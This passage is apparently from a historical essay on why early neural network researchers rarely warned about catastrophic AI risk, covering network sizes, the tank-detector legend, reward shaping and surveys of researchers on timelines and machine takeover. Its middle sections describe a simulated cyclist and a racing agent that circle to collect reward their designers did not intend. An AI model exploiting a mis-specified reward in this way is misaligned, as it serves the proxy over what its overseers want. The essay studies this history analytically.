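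LeCun was willing to offend the people who decided whether his papers appeared, so low standing did not simply make network researchers afraid to speak. But he was defending his own method, and if he persuaded his audience, his field would gain money, students and places at conferences. A warning about loss of control would have taken as much courage and gained the field nothing. This lack of benefit explains how low standing may have discouraged warnings more convincingly than fear alone, because it also explains why the same people were so outspoken about everything else.

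Researchers with secure positions had less need to win acceptance, however, and many of them didn't discuss danger either. Influential conference papers on support vector machines and other fashionable methods mentioned harm no more often than neural network papers did. Several leading network researchers continued to dismiss the danger after 2012, when their field was well funded and respected.

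## Brain models, small systems and the failures researchers did study

Many network researchers, including some with secure positions, wanted to understand how brains work rather than build a powerful machine, and the networks they built for this were tiny. They could easily go through a career without asking whether a network might escape control. But researchers did study other ways a learning machine could go wrong, and one failure published in 1998 looks in hindsight like a small example of the badly stated purpose Norbert Wiener warned about.

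### Explaining the brain

In *Principles of Neurodynamics*, Rosenblatt insisted that a perceptron is "first and foremost a brain model, not an invention for pattern recognition". He used "brain model" to mean a system that people understand and suppose to share the essential features of one they don't, whether or not anyone has built it. He had intended "perceptron" as a generic name for theoretical networks of this kind, like "neutron" or "electron", and it annoyed him when people asked how Perceptron was performing, as if it were a particular piece of hardware.

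Rosenblatt's original question was about memory. The psychologist Karl Lashley had found that memories did not seem to be stored in any one place in the brain, and Rosenblatt wanted a mechanism to explain this. A network that spreads each memory over many weights was a natural candidate.

The book's table of contents gives a rough idea of his priorities. Its more than 600 pages include whole chapters on how perceptrons perform in psychological experiments, such as telling two figures apart or detecting one against a noisy background. The section on mechanisms of motivation takes up about two pages, and the one on physical models and engineering applications about three. A reader worried about machines would most want to know about those two subjects, because they cover what drives the machine and what people might use it for.

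Rosenblatt always studied the perceptron as part of a closed system that included an environment and "a control mechanism or experimenter", which changed the perceptron's memory by well-defined rules. Any laboratory scientist might describe an experiment this way, but the description leaves little room for considering what would happen if the experimenter lost control.

The revival of the 1980s had psychological aims too. The *Parallel Distributed Processing* volumes of 1986 were subtitled *Explorations in the Microstructure of Cognition*. In *Parallel Networks that Learn to Pronounce English Text*, Sejnowski and Rosenberg (1987) described NETtalk, a network that learned to turn written English into speech sounds. Their main goal was to explore how networks distribute information "rather than achieve perfect performance", and they were pleased by how human its performance looked. Its errors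 fell with practice along the same kind of curve as people's. It remembered more when they spaced out its practice. When they damaged its weights at random, it got worse gradually, then relearned faster than it had first learned. Early in training it babbled, using one vowel for all vowels and one consonant for all consonants.

Geoffrey Hinton also wanted to learn how the brain works, which was one of the goals of his CIFAR programme. Researchers with this aim measure progress partly by how closely a network's learning resembles a person's. A network that makes the mistakes children make when learning to read may be a better model of a child than one that reads brilliantly but learns nothing like a child.

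Still, the wish to explain the brain can't by itself account for how rarely researchers discussed catastrophic risk. An accurate working model of a brain would have a mind, and possibly motives. Warren McCulloch modelled brains too, and he talked freely about machines that might outlive humanity. The researchers who built cheque-reading networks in the 1990s weren't trying to explain the brain, and their papers rarely discussed danger either.

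### Four networks and their sizes

The networks were small for most of the period. Their number of adjustable weights gives an idea of the scale, though it is a crude measure of what a network can learn.

| System | Date | Task | Adjustable weights |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mark I Perceptron | about 1960 | Recognising letters and simple shapes | 512 |
| NETtalk | 1987 | Pronouncing English text | 18,629 |
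| LeNet-5 | 1998 | Reading handwritten digits | 60,000 |
| AlexNet | 2012 | Sorting photographs into 1,000 classes | 60 million |

Each weight in the Mark I was a potentiometer, a component like a volume knob, and a small electric motor turned it during training. The web page *Mark I Perceptron* gives the total as 512 weights, one for each unit in the middle layer. A separate weight from every middle unit to each of the eight outputs would have required 4,096. The *Mark I Perceptron Operators' Manual* (Hay, Lynch and Smith, 1960) has a section on protecting the memory from accidental changes.

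NETtalk looked at seven letters at a time and chose a sound for the middle one. It used 29 input units for each letter, which makes 203, and had 80 hidden units and 26 outputs. The number of weights follows from this:

203 × 80 + 80 × 26 + 309 thresholds = 18,629

Sejnowski and Rosenberg estimated that each weight needed only about four bits of precision. The network therefore held about 75,000 bits, less than a tenth the size of the pronunciation table in a commercial speech synthesiser of the time. After 50 passes through 1,024 words of a child's speech, it got 95% of the sounds right. On the next 439 words from the same child, which it had not been trained on, it got 78% right.

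*Gradient-Based Learning Applied to Document Recognition* (LeCun, Bottou and colleagues, 1998) presents LeNet-5, a digit-reading network with far more connections than weights. Its first layer has six small filters, each with 25 weights and one adjustable constant, for a total of 156 numbers. The network applies the same filters at every position in the image, so these 156 numbers serve 122,304 connections, and the network can recognise a stroke wherever it appears. LeNet-5 was at the core of a commercial system that read millions of cheques per day according to the paper's abstract, or per month according to its introduction.

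From the Mark I to LeNet-5, the number of weights doubled about every five and a half years. A researcher in 1998 who projected that rate forward would have expected a network the size of AlexNet in about 2053, but AlexNet appeared in 2012. The exact date means little, because these systems are famous ones and not necessarily the largest of their day, but nobody could have predicted the later jump from the earlier trend.

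### Why a digit reader raises few questions about control

These systems seemed harmless partly because they were small and partly because three of the four networks in the table only labeled images. The checkers program from which Wiener drew his warning was also small, but it chose moves to win.

After LeCun and colleagues trained LeNet-5, its weights stayed fixed. The network receives an image, calculates a score for each of the ten digits and stops. Its answer for one cheque does not affect which cheque comes next. The researchers adjusted the weights during training to reduce a measure of error, but the finished network does not search for ways to reduce it further. It can only choose a digit, so it can't find a shortcut that nobody foresaw.

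A classifier can still do a lot of harm if someone connects it to a missile, but people can see that danger without knowing how the network learned. Its builders would naturally ask how often it is wrong and which mistakes it makes. Perceptron researchers were asking these questions by 1961. In trials reported that year in *Perceptron Applications in Photo Interpretation*, a perceptron looking for the letter X found it every time, but also raised a false alarm for 59% of the other letters. Another, trained to find the letter O among simple shapes, often picked D.

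In reinforcement learning, what the machine does now affects what it meets next. At each step it is in some state, chooses an action, receives a reward and moves to another state. As Klassen (2016), in *Policy invariance under reward transformations*, sets out, it tries to make the expected value of this sum as large as possible:

R₁ + γR₂ + γ²R₃ + …

R₁ is the reward for the first step, R₂ for the second, and so on. The discount factor γ (gamma) is usually a little below 1, so later rewards count for less. A learner of this kind can give up a reward now for a larger one later, and it can find a way to earn reward that the person who specified the rewards never thought of. If that person specified the rewards slightly wrong, a better learner will collect more reward but may do less of what the person wanted. Reinforcement learning researchers therefore had much more reason to think about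 control than people who built digit readers, even though their systems were small too.

### Reading and certifying a trained network

The failures researchers studied were mostly ordinary malfunctions, starting with the difficulty of knowing what a network had learned. A trained network is a list of numbers, and many different lists may work equally well. Sejnowski and Rosenberg found that versions of NETtalk could perform alike even though their individual weights and hidden units were completely different. When they grouped the patterns of activity in the hidden layer by similarity, they found that the different networks represented the links between letters and sounds in much the same way. They could therefore learn something about a network of 80 hidden units by comparing its patterns of activity, but not by reading its weights one at a time.

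In another approach, rule extraction, researchers try to replace a trained network with readable rules that give the same answers. This can be easy for a single neuron. If it has three on-off inputs with a weight of 2 each and a threshold of 3, the rule is "answer yes when at least two inputs are on". Finding rules soon becomes hard with unequal weights and more inputs, because each extra input doubles the number of combinations, and thirty inputs have more than a billion. Researchers must then accept either rules that only approximate the network or a list of rules too long to read.

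People outside the research community also knew about the problem. *The Neural Net Tank Urban Legend*, an essay that collects versions of a famous story about neural networks, quotes a 1998 article by Neil Fraser, who thought any trained network with more than a few dozen neurons was "virtually impossible to analyze and understand". A 2003 computer science textbook put the limit at 10 to 20 neurons. NETtalk suggests that both were too pessimistic, though knowing how a network groups letters is not enough to predict every answer it will give.

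That gap matters when somebody has to certify a network for a use where mistakes could injure people. LeNet-5 takes an image of 32 by 32 pixels. Even if every pixel could only be black or white, there would be 2¹⁰²⁴ possible images, so nobody could test them all. A tester must rely on a sample. Suppose the true failure rate is p and the network passes n independent tests without a failure. The chance of passing them all is (1 − p)ⁿ. Setting this equal to 5% gives:

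p ≈ 3/n

After three million tests without a failure, a tester can be 95% confident that the network fails less than once in a million cases. Most developers could not run that many tests on a new aircraft or a rare disease. In 1994 the computer scientist Fernando Pereira wrote in RISKS, an online digest about computer hazards, that the evaluation of complex statistical models, "let alone certification and legal standing", was still very much open. He thought this applied to any model trained on data, not only neural networks.

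The calculation also assumes that the tests resemble real use. So does the usual theory of learning from examples. LeCun and colleagues give a formula for how much worse a network does on new examples than on the ones it trained on:

gap = k × (h/P)^α

P is the number of training examples, h measures how complex the machine is, k is a constant, and α is between 0.5 and 1. If α is 0.5, quadrupling the number of examples halves the gap. This is true only when the new examples come from the same source as the old ones. If they don't, a network can pass a fair test and still fail in use.

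### The tank detector

Pereira then asked his readers about a story that makes this point. In the version that Hubert and Stuart Dreyfus, two well-known critics of AI, published in 1992, the army trained a network to recognise tanks partly hidden in a wood. The network did well, even on photographs kept out of its training, but it failed completely on new photographs taken in the same wood. Eventually someone noticed that the original pictures with tanks came from a sunny day and those without tanks from a cloudy one, so the network had learned to recognise shadows.

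The tank incident probably never happened. *The Neural Net Tank Urban Legend* lists dozens of retellings, which differ on almost every detail. The tanks are American, Soviet or made of plywood. The network learns the weather, the time of day or a difference in film development. In some versions, the photos with tanks are the cloudy ones. One man remembered hearing the story told about pigeons in 1984. No version leads back to an actual report. In *Detecting Tanks* (2015), Jeff Kaufman noticed that the Dreyfuses' article calls the story a "legend", while a book by Hubert Dreyfus from the same year repeats it almost word for word without that warning.

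In 1962 and 1963, however, Laveen Kanal and his colleagues at Philco-Ford did build a layered network to find tanks in aerial photographs. Kanal recalled in 1991 that it had worked well enough for the army to classify the final reports. The computer scientist Edward Fredkin remembered going to a talk at about that time on a network that detected tanks, and suggesting at the end that it had merely learned to tell bright pictures from dim ones. *The Neural Net Tank Urban Legend* argues that people repeated Fredkin's suggestion until they were describing it as something researchers had discovered.

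This seems plausible, especially since Kanal's team processed photographs in a way that removed differences in overall brightness. But it is conjecture that Fredkin heard a talk about Kanal's project rather than another one, and a secret project that failed embarrassingly might have left no public record.

Marvin Minsky told a similar story, which is more credible because he said he had been there. A friend in Italy had trained a perceptron to distinguish chorales by Bach from chorales by music students. Minsky looked through the pages and saw that the notes in one bottom corner were enough to tell them apart. His friend checked and agreed that the perceptron had used those notes. Minsky told this story in 2011, long after the event, and in the same talk he repeated the tank story as fact.

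Whether or not anyone ever built the tank detector, teachers and textbook writers were warning by the 1990s that a network can score perfectly and still have learned the wrong thing. They usually advised choosing training data carefully. In 2008 Eliezer Yudkowsky, who had long warned that advanced AI might destroy humanity, retold the story to illustrate a fundamental problem in AI, and he also used it in a chapter on AI as a global risk. He had no better evidence than the textbook writers, but he was concerned with what would happen if people made the same mistake with something far more powerful than a tank detector.

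### The cyclist who rode in circles

The failure closest to Wiener's concern came from what people rewarded, rather than from a badly chosen set of photographs. Randløv and Alstrøm (1998), in *Learning to Drive a Bicycle Using Reinforcement Learning and Shaping*, trained a simulated cyclist to balance and then to ride to a goal. A beginner hardly ever reaches a distant goal by luck, so if the only reward comes at the goal, it learns nothing for a long time. They therefore added smaller rewards for progress along the way, a technique from behavioural psychology called shaping.

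In their first experiments, Randløv and Alstrøm rewarded the cyclist for riding towards the goal but did not punish it for riding away. According to a passage that Klassen quotes, it rode in circles around the starting point, with a radius of 20 to 50 metres. They recognised that their rewards had encouraged this.

Suppose, for example, that a lap takes the cyclist from a distance of 10 to 8 and back to 10, and that the cyclist earns one point for each unit it moves closer.

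| Move | Distance | Approach pays, retreat is free | Potential-based reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| Towards the goal | 10 to 8 | +2 | +2 |
| Away from the goal | 8 to 10 | 0 | −2 |
| Whole lap | | +2 | 0 |

If retreating carries no penalty, every lap earns 2 points, and the number of laps is unlimited. If reaching the goal earns 100, riding straight there earns 110 in total and ends the ride. Circling passes that total on the 56th lap. A discount factor limits the total from circling, but the limit can still be high. With γ at 0.99 for each move, circling forever is worth 2/(1 − γ²), or about 100, which would still beat a direct ride to a goal worth 50.

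Penalizing time does not necessarily help either. In Klassen's example, every step earns a reward of −1, and a step towards the goal earns an extra 3. One step forward and one step back therefore earn 2 − 1 = 1, so going back and forth still increases the total reward.

Ng, Harada and Russell (1999), in *Policy Invariance Under Reward Transformations*, found a general repair. The designer gives every state s a number Φ(s), called its potential, which works like height on a hill. A move from state s to state s′ then earns this extra reward:

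F = γΦ(s′) − Φ(s)

For the cyclist, let the potential be minus the distance to the goal, and let γ be 1. Riding from a distance of 10 to a distance of 8 earns −8 − (−10) = +2, and riding back earns −10 − (−8) = −2, so the lap earns zero. Any other loop also earns zero, because it ends at the same potential where it started.

When γ is below 1, a single lap no longer comes to exactly zero, but the repair still works. If one adds up the extra rewards over n moves, with later ones discounted as usual, nearly everything cancels and leaves:

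γⁿΦ(last state) − Φ(first state)

As the ride goes on, the first term shrinks to nothing. What remains depends only on where the cyclist started, and here it is 10. The cyclist gets the same 10 points for circling for ever as for riding straight to the goal, so the extra reward can't make circling more attractive. It still helps with learning, because the cyclist finds out at once that it is going the right way. (The version of the proof that Klassen presents for γ = 1 also assumes that every ride ends sooner or later.)

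Ng and colleagues also proved that, without further knowledge of the problem, this is the only form of added reward guaranteed to leave the best behaviour unchanged. The course notes *Reward Shaping* describe them as re-establishing one part of this result, and mention related work by Porteus from 1975.

### A design nuisance or a small case of Wiener's problem?

Reinforcement learning researchers treated the circling as a design nuisance. Ng and colleagues classed such failures among the "well-known 'bugs'" of reward shaping. In *Potential-Based Shaping and Q-Value Initialization are Equivalent*, Wiewiora called shaping "a powerful but precarious means of improving reinforcement learning performance". He showed that a designer can get the same effect without extra reward by building the potentials into the learner's initial guesses about how good each action is. Researchers in this literature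 were asking how to make a machine learn faster without spoiling what it learned.

They had good reasons to see it that way. Everyone knew what the cyclist was supposed to do, and the reward for approaching the goal was only a training aid. Anyone who plotted the bicycle's path could see that something was wrong, and starting again took little computer time. Wiener's argument depends on a machine doing irreversible harm before people can stop it, and a simulated bicycle could not do such harm. After 1999, a theorem also made the matter look settled.

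But the theorem solves a narrower problem than Wiener's. It guarantees that the extra rewards will not change which behaviour is best according to the original reward. If the original reward is wrong, as it would be in Wiener's bottle factory, potential-based shaping preserves the mistake, and no choice of Φ will reveal it to the designers.

The cyclist was therefore a small example of part of Wiener's problem. It did what its designers had rewarded instead of what they wanted, but without the high speed or irreversible consequences that concerned Wiener. Stuart Russell, one of the three people who proved the theorem, later became one of the best-known AI researchers to warn about machines with badly specified objectives. The 1999 theorem was evidently compatible with that worry, even if it did not lead most readers to share it.

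It would have been reasonable, to some extent, to extrapolate from the bicycle to more powerful machines in 1998, because the failure did not depend on the cyclist being unintelligent. A better learner would have found the loop sooner, and might have found others that were harder to spot. The designers could easily recognise the mistake because their goal was to reach a particular place, but most things people want are much harder to specify.

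Specifying a reward correctly remained difficult. OpenAI described an agent that was supposed to win a racing game but instead went round in circles collecting reward. More than twenty years after the cyclist, *Reward (Mis)design for Autonomous Driving* (2021) identified widespread flaws in the rewards that researchers had published for self-driving cars, which can kill people. It also found that people commonly designed rewards by trial and error.

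A researcher who predicted human extinction from the circling bicycle in 1998 would have been guessing. To cause a catastrophe, a machine would have had to be capable across many kinds of task, control something whose effects people could not easily undo, and act too quickly or too obscurely for them to intervene. The bicycle result was no evidence that anyone would build such a machine, and reinforcement learning's great success at the time was a program that played backgammon.

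Richard Sutton did not warn in his 2001 essays that the same mistake could be disastrous in a machine that people could not stop, though such a warning would have been justified. How seriously people took it would have depended largely on how soon they expected such a machine.

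## The belief that human-level AI was remote

Before 2012, many AI researchers thought that human-level AI, a machine about as capable as a person across most intellectual tasks, was at least several decades away. This belief explains less than one might expect about why they rarely discussed catastrophe. Although it is perhaps the most natural explanation, since there seems little point in warning people about a machine that nobody alive will build, researchers' timelines (their forecasts of when human-level AI will arrive) were a poor guide to how dangerous they thought it would be.

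### From "far off" to "no need to discuss it"

In 2011 Alexander Kruel, who posted on the web forum LessWrong as XiXiDu, began emailing researchers to ask what they thought about the risks of AI. *Q&A with Jürgen Schmidhuber on risks from AI* (XiXiDu, 2011) paraphrases one researcher, who did not want to be named, as saying that an AI could in principle take over the world but that AI posed no threat at present. The researcher expected the issue to become more pressing at some point, but thought that until then people were much more likely to destroy themselves in some other way.

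This is sensible as far as it goes, but it justifies ignoring the subject only with some further premises, which people seldom stated:

- The forecast is reliable enough to plan around.
- Preparing for the machine takes less time than remains.
- Work done early would be useless.

The first two premises are about timing. Waiting is safe only if:

years of waiting + years of preparation < years until the machine arrives

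Preparation for human-level AI has to finish before the machine arrives, much as Norbert Wiener said people must intervene in a fast machine before it finishes acting, though the time available is decades rather than seconds. Nobody knows when human-level AI will arrive, so one can only estimate the chance that it comes too early. Nils Nilsson, a founder of AI research at Stanford, gave Kruel a 10% chance by 2030, 50% by 2050 and 90% by 2100 for machines that could do about 80% of human jobs at least as well as people. If preparation took twenty years, an invented figure, starting in 2010 would have left a 10% chance of finishing too late, and waiting until 2030 would have raised it to 50%. A researcher could therefore accept Nilsson's dates, think of human-level AI as forty years off, and still have good reason to start at once. Nilsson himself wanted safety work to begin with slightly more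 money and expand as the machines got closer.

The forecasts were not reliable enough to plan around. The dates that respondents gave Kruel for an even chance of human-level AI ranged from 2020 to 2200. Some respondents thought that forecasters usually expect things too soon. David Plaisted, a computer scientist at the University of North Carolina, says in *Q&A with experts on risks from AI 2* that human-level intelligence "is always later than people think it will be". That was a fair reason to doubt predictions of AI within ten years, but it gave little support to predictions that AI was a century away. Between surveys of AI researchers in 2022 and 2023, by contrast, the forecast date for an even chance that machines would outperform people at every task moved 13 years earlier. If the long-term future is hidden in fog, as Geoffrey Hinton argued in 2012, then predicting a distant date is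 no safer than predicting a near one.

Hardly anyone estimated how long preparation would take. Kruel asked some researchers how much money the work needed, but not how many years.

There are better arguments for the premise that early work would be useless. The economist Robin Hanson, who thought human-level AI was at least a century away, made several of them in AI Impacts' *Conversation with Robin Hanson*. He argued that resources spent now are not available later, when people will know more about the problem, and that useful work on a future problem usually starts from a concrete design rather than an abstract description of a system. He also expected people to see specific signs of trouble before it was too late. Even Shane Legg, one of the most worried people Kruel interviewed, partly agreed. He saw a "chicken and egg issue", since it is hard to make something safe before anyone understands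 how it will work.

Yet some early work was clearly possible. The 1999 theorem on reward shaping came from problems with small systems, such as a simulated bicycle, and it still applies to much larger ones. It would have been reasonable to do a little more work of this kind in 1999, though not to spend large sums on it.

Even if all the premises are true, they only justify not working on the problem, and talking about it takes much less effort. Astronomers readily tell the public that the Sun will one day make the Earth uninhabitable, and Alan Turing publicly discussed a machine takeover even though he called it remote. So the belief that human-level AI was remote best explains the silence if speaking also carried some risk. A researcher who risked sounding like the perceptron's publicity had little reason to bring up a danger that seemed a century away.

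Machine learning researchers reasoned somewhat like this a few years later. *When Will AI Exceed Human Performance?* (2017) reports a survey sent to 1,634 researchers, of whom 352 replied. The blog Slate Star Codex interpreted the answers to mean that researchers thought serious problems with machines' goals were plausible but saw little point in working on them yet. The blog also reported that 29% thought the argument for an intelligence explosion was likely to be broadly correct, and another 21% gave it about even odds. But these researchers had seen deep learning succeed, so their answers are only indirect evidence of what researchers thought in 1995.

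### Michie's poll of 1972

The best early evidence is a poll that Donald Michie, who led machine intelligence research at Edinburgh, published in *Machines and the Theory of Intelligence* (1973). In it, 67 British and American computer scientists working in or close to the field estimated how many years it would take to build a computing system with intelligence "at adult human level". In *Michie Survey*, AI Impacts reads his graph as a roughly even split between estimates of 20 years, 50 years and more than 50 years.

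The answers to Michie's 1972 survey were cautious for a field with a reputation for absurd optimism. In *Michie and overoptimism*, Grace (2015) noted that almost three quarters of the predictions had not yet been proved wrong. Respondents who answered 50 years were predicting human-level AI in 2022.

Michie also reported answers to a question about the risk of an ultimate "takeover" of human affairs by intelligent machines. About half of those who replied called the risk "negligible". Most of the others called it "substantial", and a few chose "overwhelming". He does not say how many people answered this question, but if all 67 did, more than 30 considered the risk substantial or overwhelming.

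Almost everyone in the poll thought human-level AI was at least twenty years away, yet many of them took the risk seriously. This weakens the argument that researchers rarely discussed the risk because they thought human-level AI was remote. But answering a questionnaire is much easier than raising the subject in public, which few of the 67 seem to have done.

The poll is also weak evidence of what neural network researchers believed. Michie did not list the respondents, but his article is about game-playing programs, robot planning and language, and does not discuss neural networks. Most of the people he considered machine intelligence researchers in 1972 probably used symbolic methods.

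According to Powell's *The 'artificial intelligentsia' and its discontents* (2023), the questionnaire came from a meeting that Michie organised in June 1972 at the Villa Serbelloni on Lake Como. Ten men, mostly AI researchers, spent several days discussing the social implications of machine intelligence. They listed dangers such as "loss of control through inability to understand complex systems" and cut-throat international competition. They also thought of countermeasures. Michie's article mentions auditing computer programs and research on programs that could understand other programs. The group then signed a conclusion that the technology needed more time to develop, and recommended no action.

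John McCarthy, who gave artificial intelligence its name, said at the meeting that it was "too early to speculate". Two months earlier he had written to Michie that it was probably possible to make programs more intelligent than humans in every way. He thought nobody knew how long this would take, because some fundamental discoveries were still missing. The missing discoveries made the date uncertain but did not show that it was distant.

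Powell thinks it was disingenuous to claim that it was too early. She argues that McCarthy was himself speculating, since he expected AI to help people understand the consequences of different policies. She thinks Michie was protecting his funding, because he knew James Lighthill's critical report was coming. Michie first proposed a meeting about threats, but by the time it took place the agenda also included benefits.

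Her evidence about funding is good, but Michie's later behaviour suggests that he was not using remoteness as an excuse. He asked for £4,000 for a two-year study of the subject and tried to hold further meetings in 1974, 1975 and 1976, but could not get enough money or participants. Lord Balfour of Burleigh, a banker and the only member of the group from outside the field, told him that the others showed little support for continuing. Some of them may have sincerely believed it was "too early", and others may have said so as a polite way to drop the subject, but it is hard to tell from the records.

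### Two surveys just before 2012

In 2011, Seth Baum, Ben Goertzel and Ted Goertzel published a survey of 21 people who had attended a 2009 conference on artificial general intelligence, or roughly human-level AI. They asked respondents when machines would reach milestones such as doing research worthy of a Nobel Prize and passing the Turing test, in which a machine must pass for a person in conversation. Most respondents expected human-level AI within the coming decades, though they disagreed strongly about the timing.

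Anders Sandberg and Nick Bostrom polled people at a conference on machine intelligence in Oxford in January 2011 and received 35 replies. They asked by what year human-level machine intelligence would have a 10%, 50% and 90% chance of existing. The median answers were 2028, 2050 and 2150.

These dates are not especially remote, but people who attend a conference on building human-level AI are unusually likely to think it is possible. Carl Shulman, commenting on XiXiDu's interview with Schmidhuber, described a survey at an earlier AGI conference, probably the 2009 one. The forecasts clustered within the respondents' own careers and dropped off rapidly after that. He suspected that some respondents thought their own approach had a good chance of working, and that if they couldn't build human-level AI, nobody could.

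Neither survey is good evidence of what neural network researchers believed. Most of the people Baum and his colleagues surveyed preferred combining several methods to relying on one, and the Oxford conference also attracted philosophers. The next large poll, *Future Progress in Artificial Intelligence* by Vincent Müller and Nick Bostrom, had a similar problem, because two of its groups came from conferences on AGI and on the philosophy of AI. In 2011, there was no published survey of when neural network researchers expected human-level AI.

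### Kruel's emails

Kruel's interviews are less systematic than these surveys but much more informative, because the researchers explained their answers. He told each of them that he was not a journalist and wanted to estimate "the academic awareness and perception of risks from AI". The series ran from 2011 to 2013 (Gyrodiot, 2020, *XiXiDu's AI Risk Interview Series*).

He acknowledged that he had no defined sample. He wrote to people with many citations or a good reputation, people he found on Wikipedia or by searching for terms such as "reinforcement learning", and people others suggested. In June 2011 he reported that most of them had not replied, and that a few had replied but asked him not to publish their answers. Marvin Minsky, the first person he wrote to, never answered.

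The index, *Interview series on risks from AI*, lists 36 people. About five of them were network researchers, by a generous count. Jürgen Schmidhuber ran a well-known neural network group in Switzerland, and Leo Pape worked in it. Michael Dyer worked on language using both neural networks and symbolic methods. Michael Littman worked on reinforcement learning, and Legg had studied theoretical models of superintelligent machines that learn from reward. Hinton, LeCun, Yoshua Bengio and Richard Sutton are not on the list, and it is unknown whether Kruel wrote to them.

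Kruel first asked researchers about "roughly human-level machine intelligence" and about the chance of human extinction from "badly done AI", by which he meant AI that could modify itself and was not provably safe. Several researchers objected that intelligence has no single scale. Others thought it absurd to ask for proof of safety. Pei Wang, who was trying to build general-purpose AI, asked what would have happened if the Wright brothers had needed to prove that aeroplanes were safe before building one. Kruel later asked about AI as good as humans at science, mathematics, engineering and programming, and about research on risks rather than proof of safety. Some LessWrong readers worried that his emails would put researchers off the subject.

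Some people declined to answer and explained why. One wrote that he was "a roboticist and not a futurist" and tried to avoid speculation. Another had joined a company whose policies did not allow such interviews, and a third did not feel comfortable answering in public. A fourth thought speculation about the impact of AI was best left to science-fiction writers. A fifth felt too poorly informed to give a firm opinion publicly, but added that "in private in a bar I may be more forthcoming".

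This is rare direct evidence that researchers kept their opinions on the subject out of print. It doesn't show that they were secretly worried, because they might equally have called the idea nonsense in private.

### Schmidhuber, Legg and Littman

When Kruel asked Schmidhuber how likely badly done AI was to wipe people out, he replied "Low for the next few months." Schmidhuber thought there was a high chance over the next few decades that an AI at or below human level would make itself vastly superhuman within hours or days. His main reason was that some of his own group's work seemed "almost there". He also thought that attempts to ensure that all AIs would be friendly were doomed, because once somebody published a practical recipe for a self-improving machine, many users would give it different goals, and competition for physical resources would decide which goals won.

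Schmidhuber also described his colleagues' attitude to the risks: "Some are interested in this, but most don't think it's relevant right now." This is the best support in the interviews for the explanation that researchers rarely discussed the risks because they thought human-level AI was remote, since it comes from a leading neural network researcher at the time. But it is one person's impression, and he was talking about the whole AI community.

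Legg, who had co-founded DeepMind in 2010, estimated a 10% chance of human-level AI by 2018, 50% by 2028 and 90% by 2050. He took the question about extinction to mean extinction within about a year of something like human-level AI, and answered "Maybe 5%, maybe 50%." He did not think anybody had a good estimate. He called AI his "number 1 risk for this century", with an engineered disease a close second.

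Legg was worried about the risks himself and thought that awareness of them was too low, but he wasn't sure that raising it would help, because alarmed companies and governments might start an arms race. He thought the main obstacle to interest in the risks was cultural, and would change once people took seriously the idea of human-level AI within their lifetimes. Until then, he expected the study of its risks to "remain fringe".

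Littman, then at Rutgers University, gave a 10% chance of human-level AI by 2050, 50% by 2062 and 90% by 2112. He took the first date from a graph of progress on 3-SAT, a standard computer science problem of finding true-or-false values for n variables that satisfy a list of conditions. Trying every combination takes about 2ⁿ steps, but over the years researchers had found methods that take cⁿ steps, with smaller and smaller values of c. Littman had plotted c against time and found that it roughly followed a straight line that would drop below 1 in 2050. He told LessWrong readers that he was "mostly being cheeky" and did not put much trust in predicting the future from such a graph.

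He put the chance that badly done AI would cause human extinction at "epsilon", a mathematical term for an arbitrarily small quantity. He thought that if society collapsed, the cause would be human stupidity rather than intelligent machines. He doubted that a machine could make itself much more intelligent just by thinking, because it would also have to experiment in the real world. If it had five years to do so, he raised the chance of a jump to superhuman intelligence to 1%.

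Littman thought that people were, if anything, too aware of the risks. His group sometimes demonstrated its learning algorithms on robots, because non-technical people found robots easier to appreciate than equations. After every demonstration, somebody asked whether this was "the first step toward Skynet", the computer network that tries to exterminate humanity in the *Terminator* films. He compared the question to asking a man whether he has stopped beating his wife, and complained that it stopped all useful discussion of the research.

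Littman's complaint shows that the public did ask such researchers about danger, at least in the later years, but they asked about a film, while looking at a robot that could do very little. A researcher who hears that question after every talk may well associate the whole subject with ignorance. Littman wanted the public to know enough to ask better questions, rather than have scientists simply assure them that everything was fine.

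### Combining the dates with the danger

Legg and Littman disagreed about both the date and the danger, and some simple arithmetic shows which disagreement matters more. Assuming that the AI is badly done in Kruel's sense:

chance of extinction by a given year ≈ chance that human-level AI arrives by then × chance that it causes extinction

With Legg's figures for 2050, this gives 0.9 × 0.05 = 4.5% at the low end and 0.9 × 0.5 = 45% at the high end. The table also combines one person's dates with the other's view of the danger.

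| Dates | View of the danger | By 2050 | By 2112 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Legg | Legg | 4.5% to 45% | At least 4.5% to 45% |
| Littman | Legg | 0.5% to 5% | 4.5% to 45% |
| Legg | Littman | Almost zero | Almost zero |
| Littman | Littman | Almost zero | Almost zero |

With Littman's dates instead of Legg's, the risk by 2050 is nine times smaller, but by 2112 it reaches the level that Legg's dates gave for 2050. Later dates therefore mostly postpone the risk. The risk in the meantime is still not negligible, since half a percent of the seven billion people alive in 2011 is 35 million.

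If Littman's view of the danger is used instead of Legg's, nearly all the risk disappears, whichever dates are used. If Littman's "epsilon" means one in a million, for example, the risk falls by a factor of at least 50,000. Littman was therefore unworried because of his view of the danger, and he could have accepted Legg's dates without becoming worried.

The percentages are unreliable. Legg's estimate of the danger covers a tenfold range, and one of Littman's dates came from a graph about 3-SAT. The figures also assume that the AI is badly done. If the chance of that were only 50%, and a well-made AI carried no risk, they would all halve.

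A more serious problem is that the danger may depend on the date. Legg was presumably thinking of a machine that arrived around 2028, when few people had prepared for it. If it arrived in 2100, people would have had another seventy years to learn how to make it safe, so his estimate of 5% to 50% might be much too high. The middle row of the table, which combines Littman's dates with Legg's estimate of the danger, doesn't account for this. But the extra years would help only if people used them to work on safety, and people who accept the argument from remoteness are less likely to do that.

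Littman's later statements fit this reading. *Michael Littman Quoted By The Libertarian Republic On The Risks Of AI* (Polhemus, 2015) quotes him as calling predictions of computers "suddenly waking up and turning on us" unrealistic. In *Conversation with Michael Littman* (2017), he still thought human-level AI was very far off and did not think work on its long-term risks was valuable. By September 2025 AI had advanced enormously, but he said on Amii's podcast, in *Why AI isn't as scary as you think with Michael Littman* (2025), that "Programs are not in charge, they're programs". It is unclear whether his estimate of when human-level AI would arrive had changed by then.

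### Did people with later dates worry less?

If researchers were unconcerned because they thought human-level AI was remote, those who expected it sooner should have worried more than those who expected it later. Kruel's interviews allow a rough test. The table lists some of the people who gave him both a predicted date and a view of the danger, ordered by date.

| Person | Work | Even chance of human-level AI | Danger |
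|---|---|---|---|
| Richard Loosemore | AGI and psychology | 2020 | Rejected the question |
| Monica Anderson | Language understanding | 2026 | 0.00% |
| Shane Legg | Theory of superintelligence | 2028 | "Maybe 5%, maybe 50%" |
| J. Storrs Hall | Machine ethics | 2030 | Unlikely but not inconceivable |
| Nils Nilsson | Planning and robotics | 2050 | 0.01% this century |
| Brandon Rohrer | Engineering | 2052 | Under 1% |
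| Michael Littman | Reinforcement learning | 2062 | "Epsilon" |
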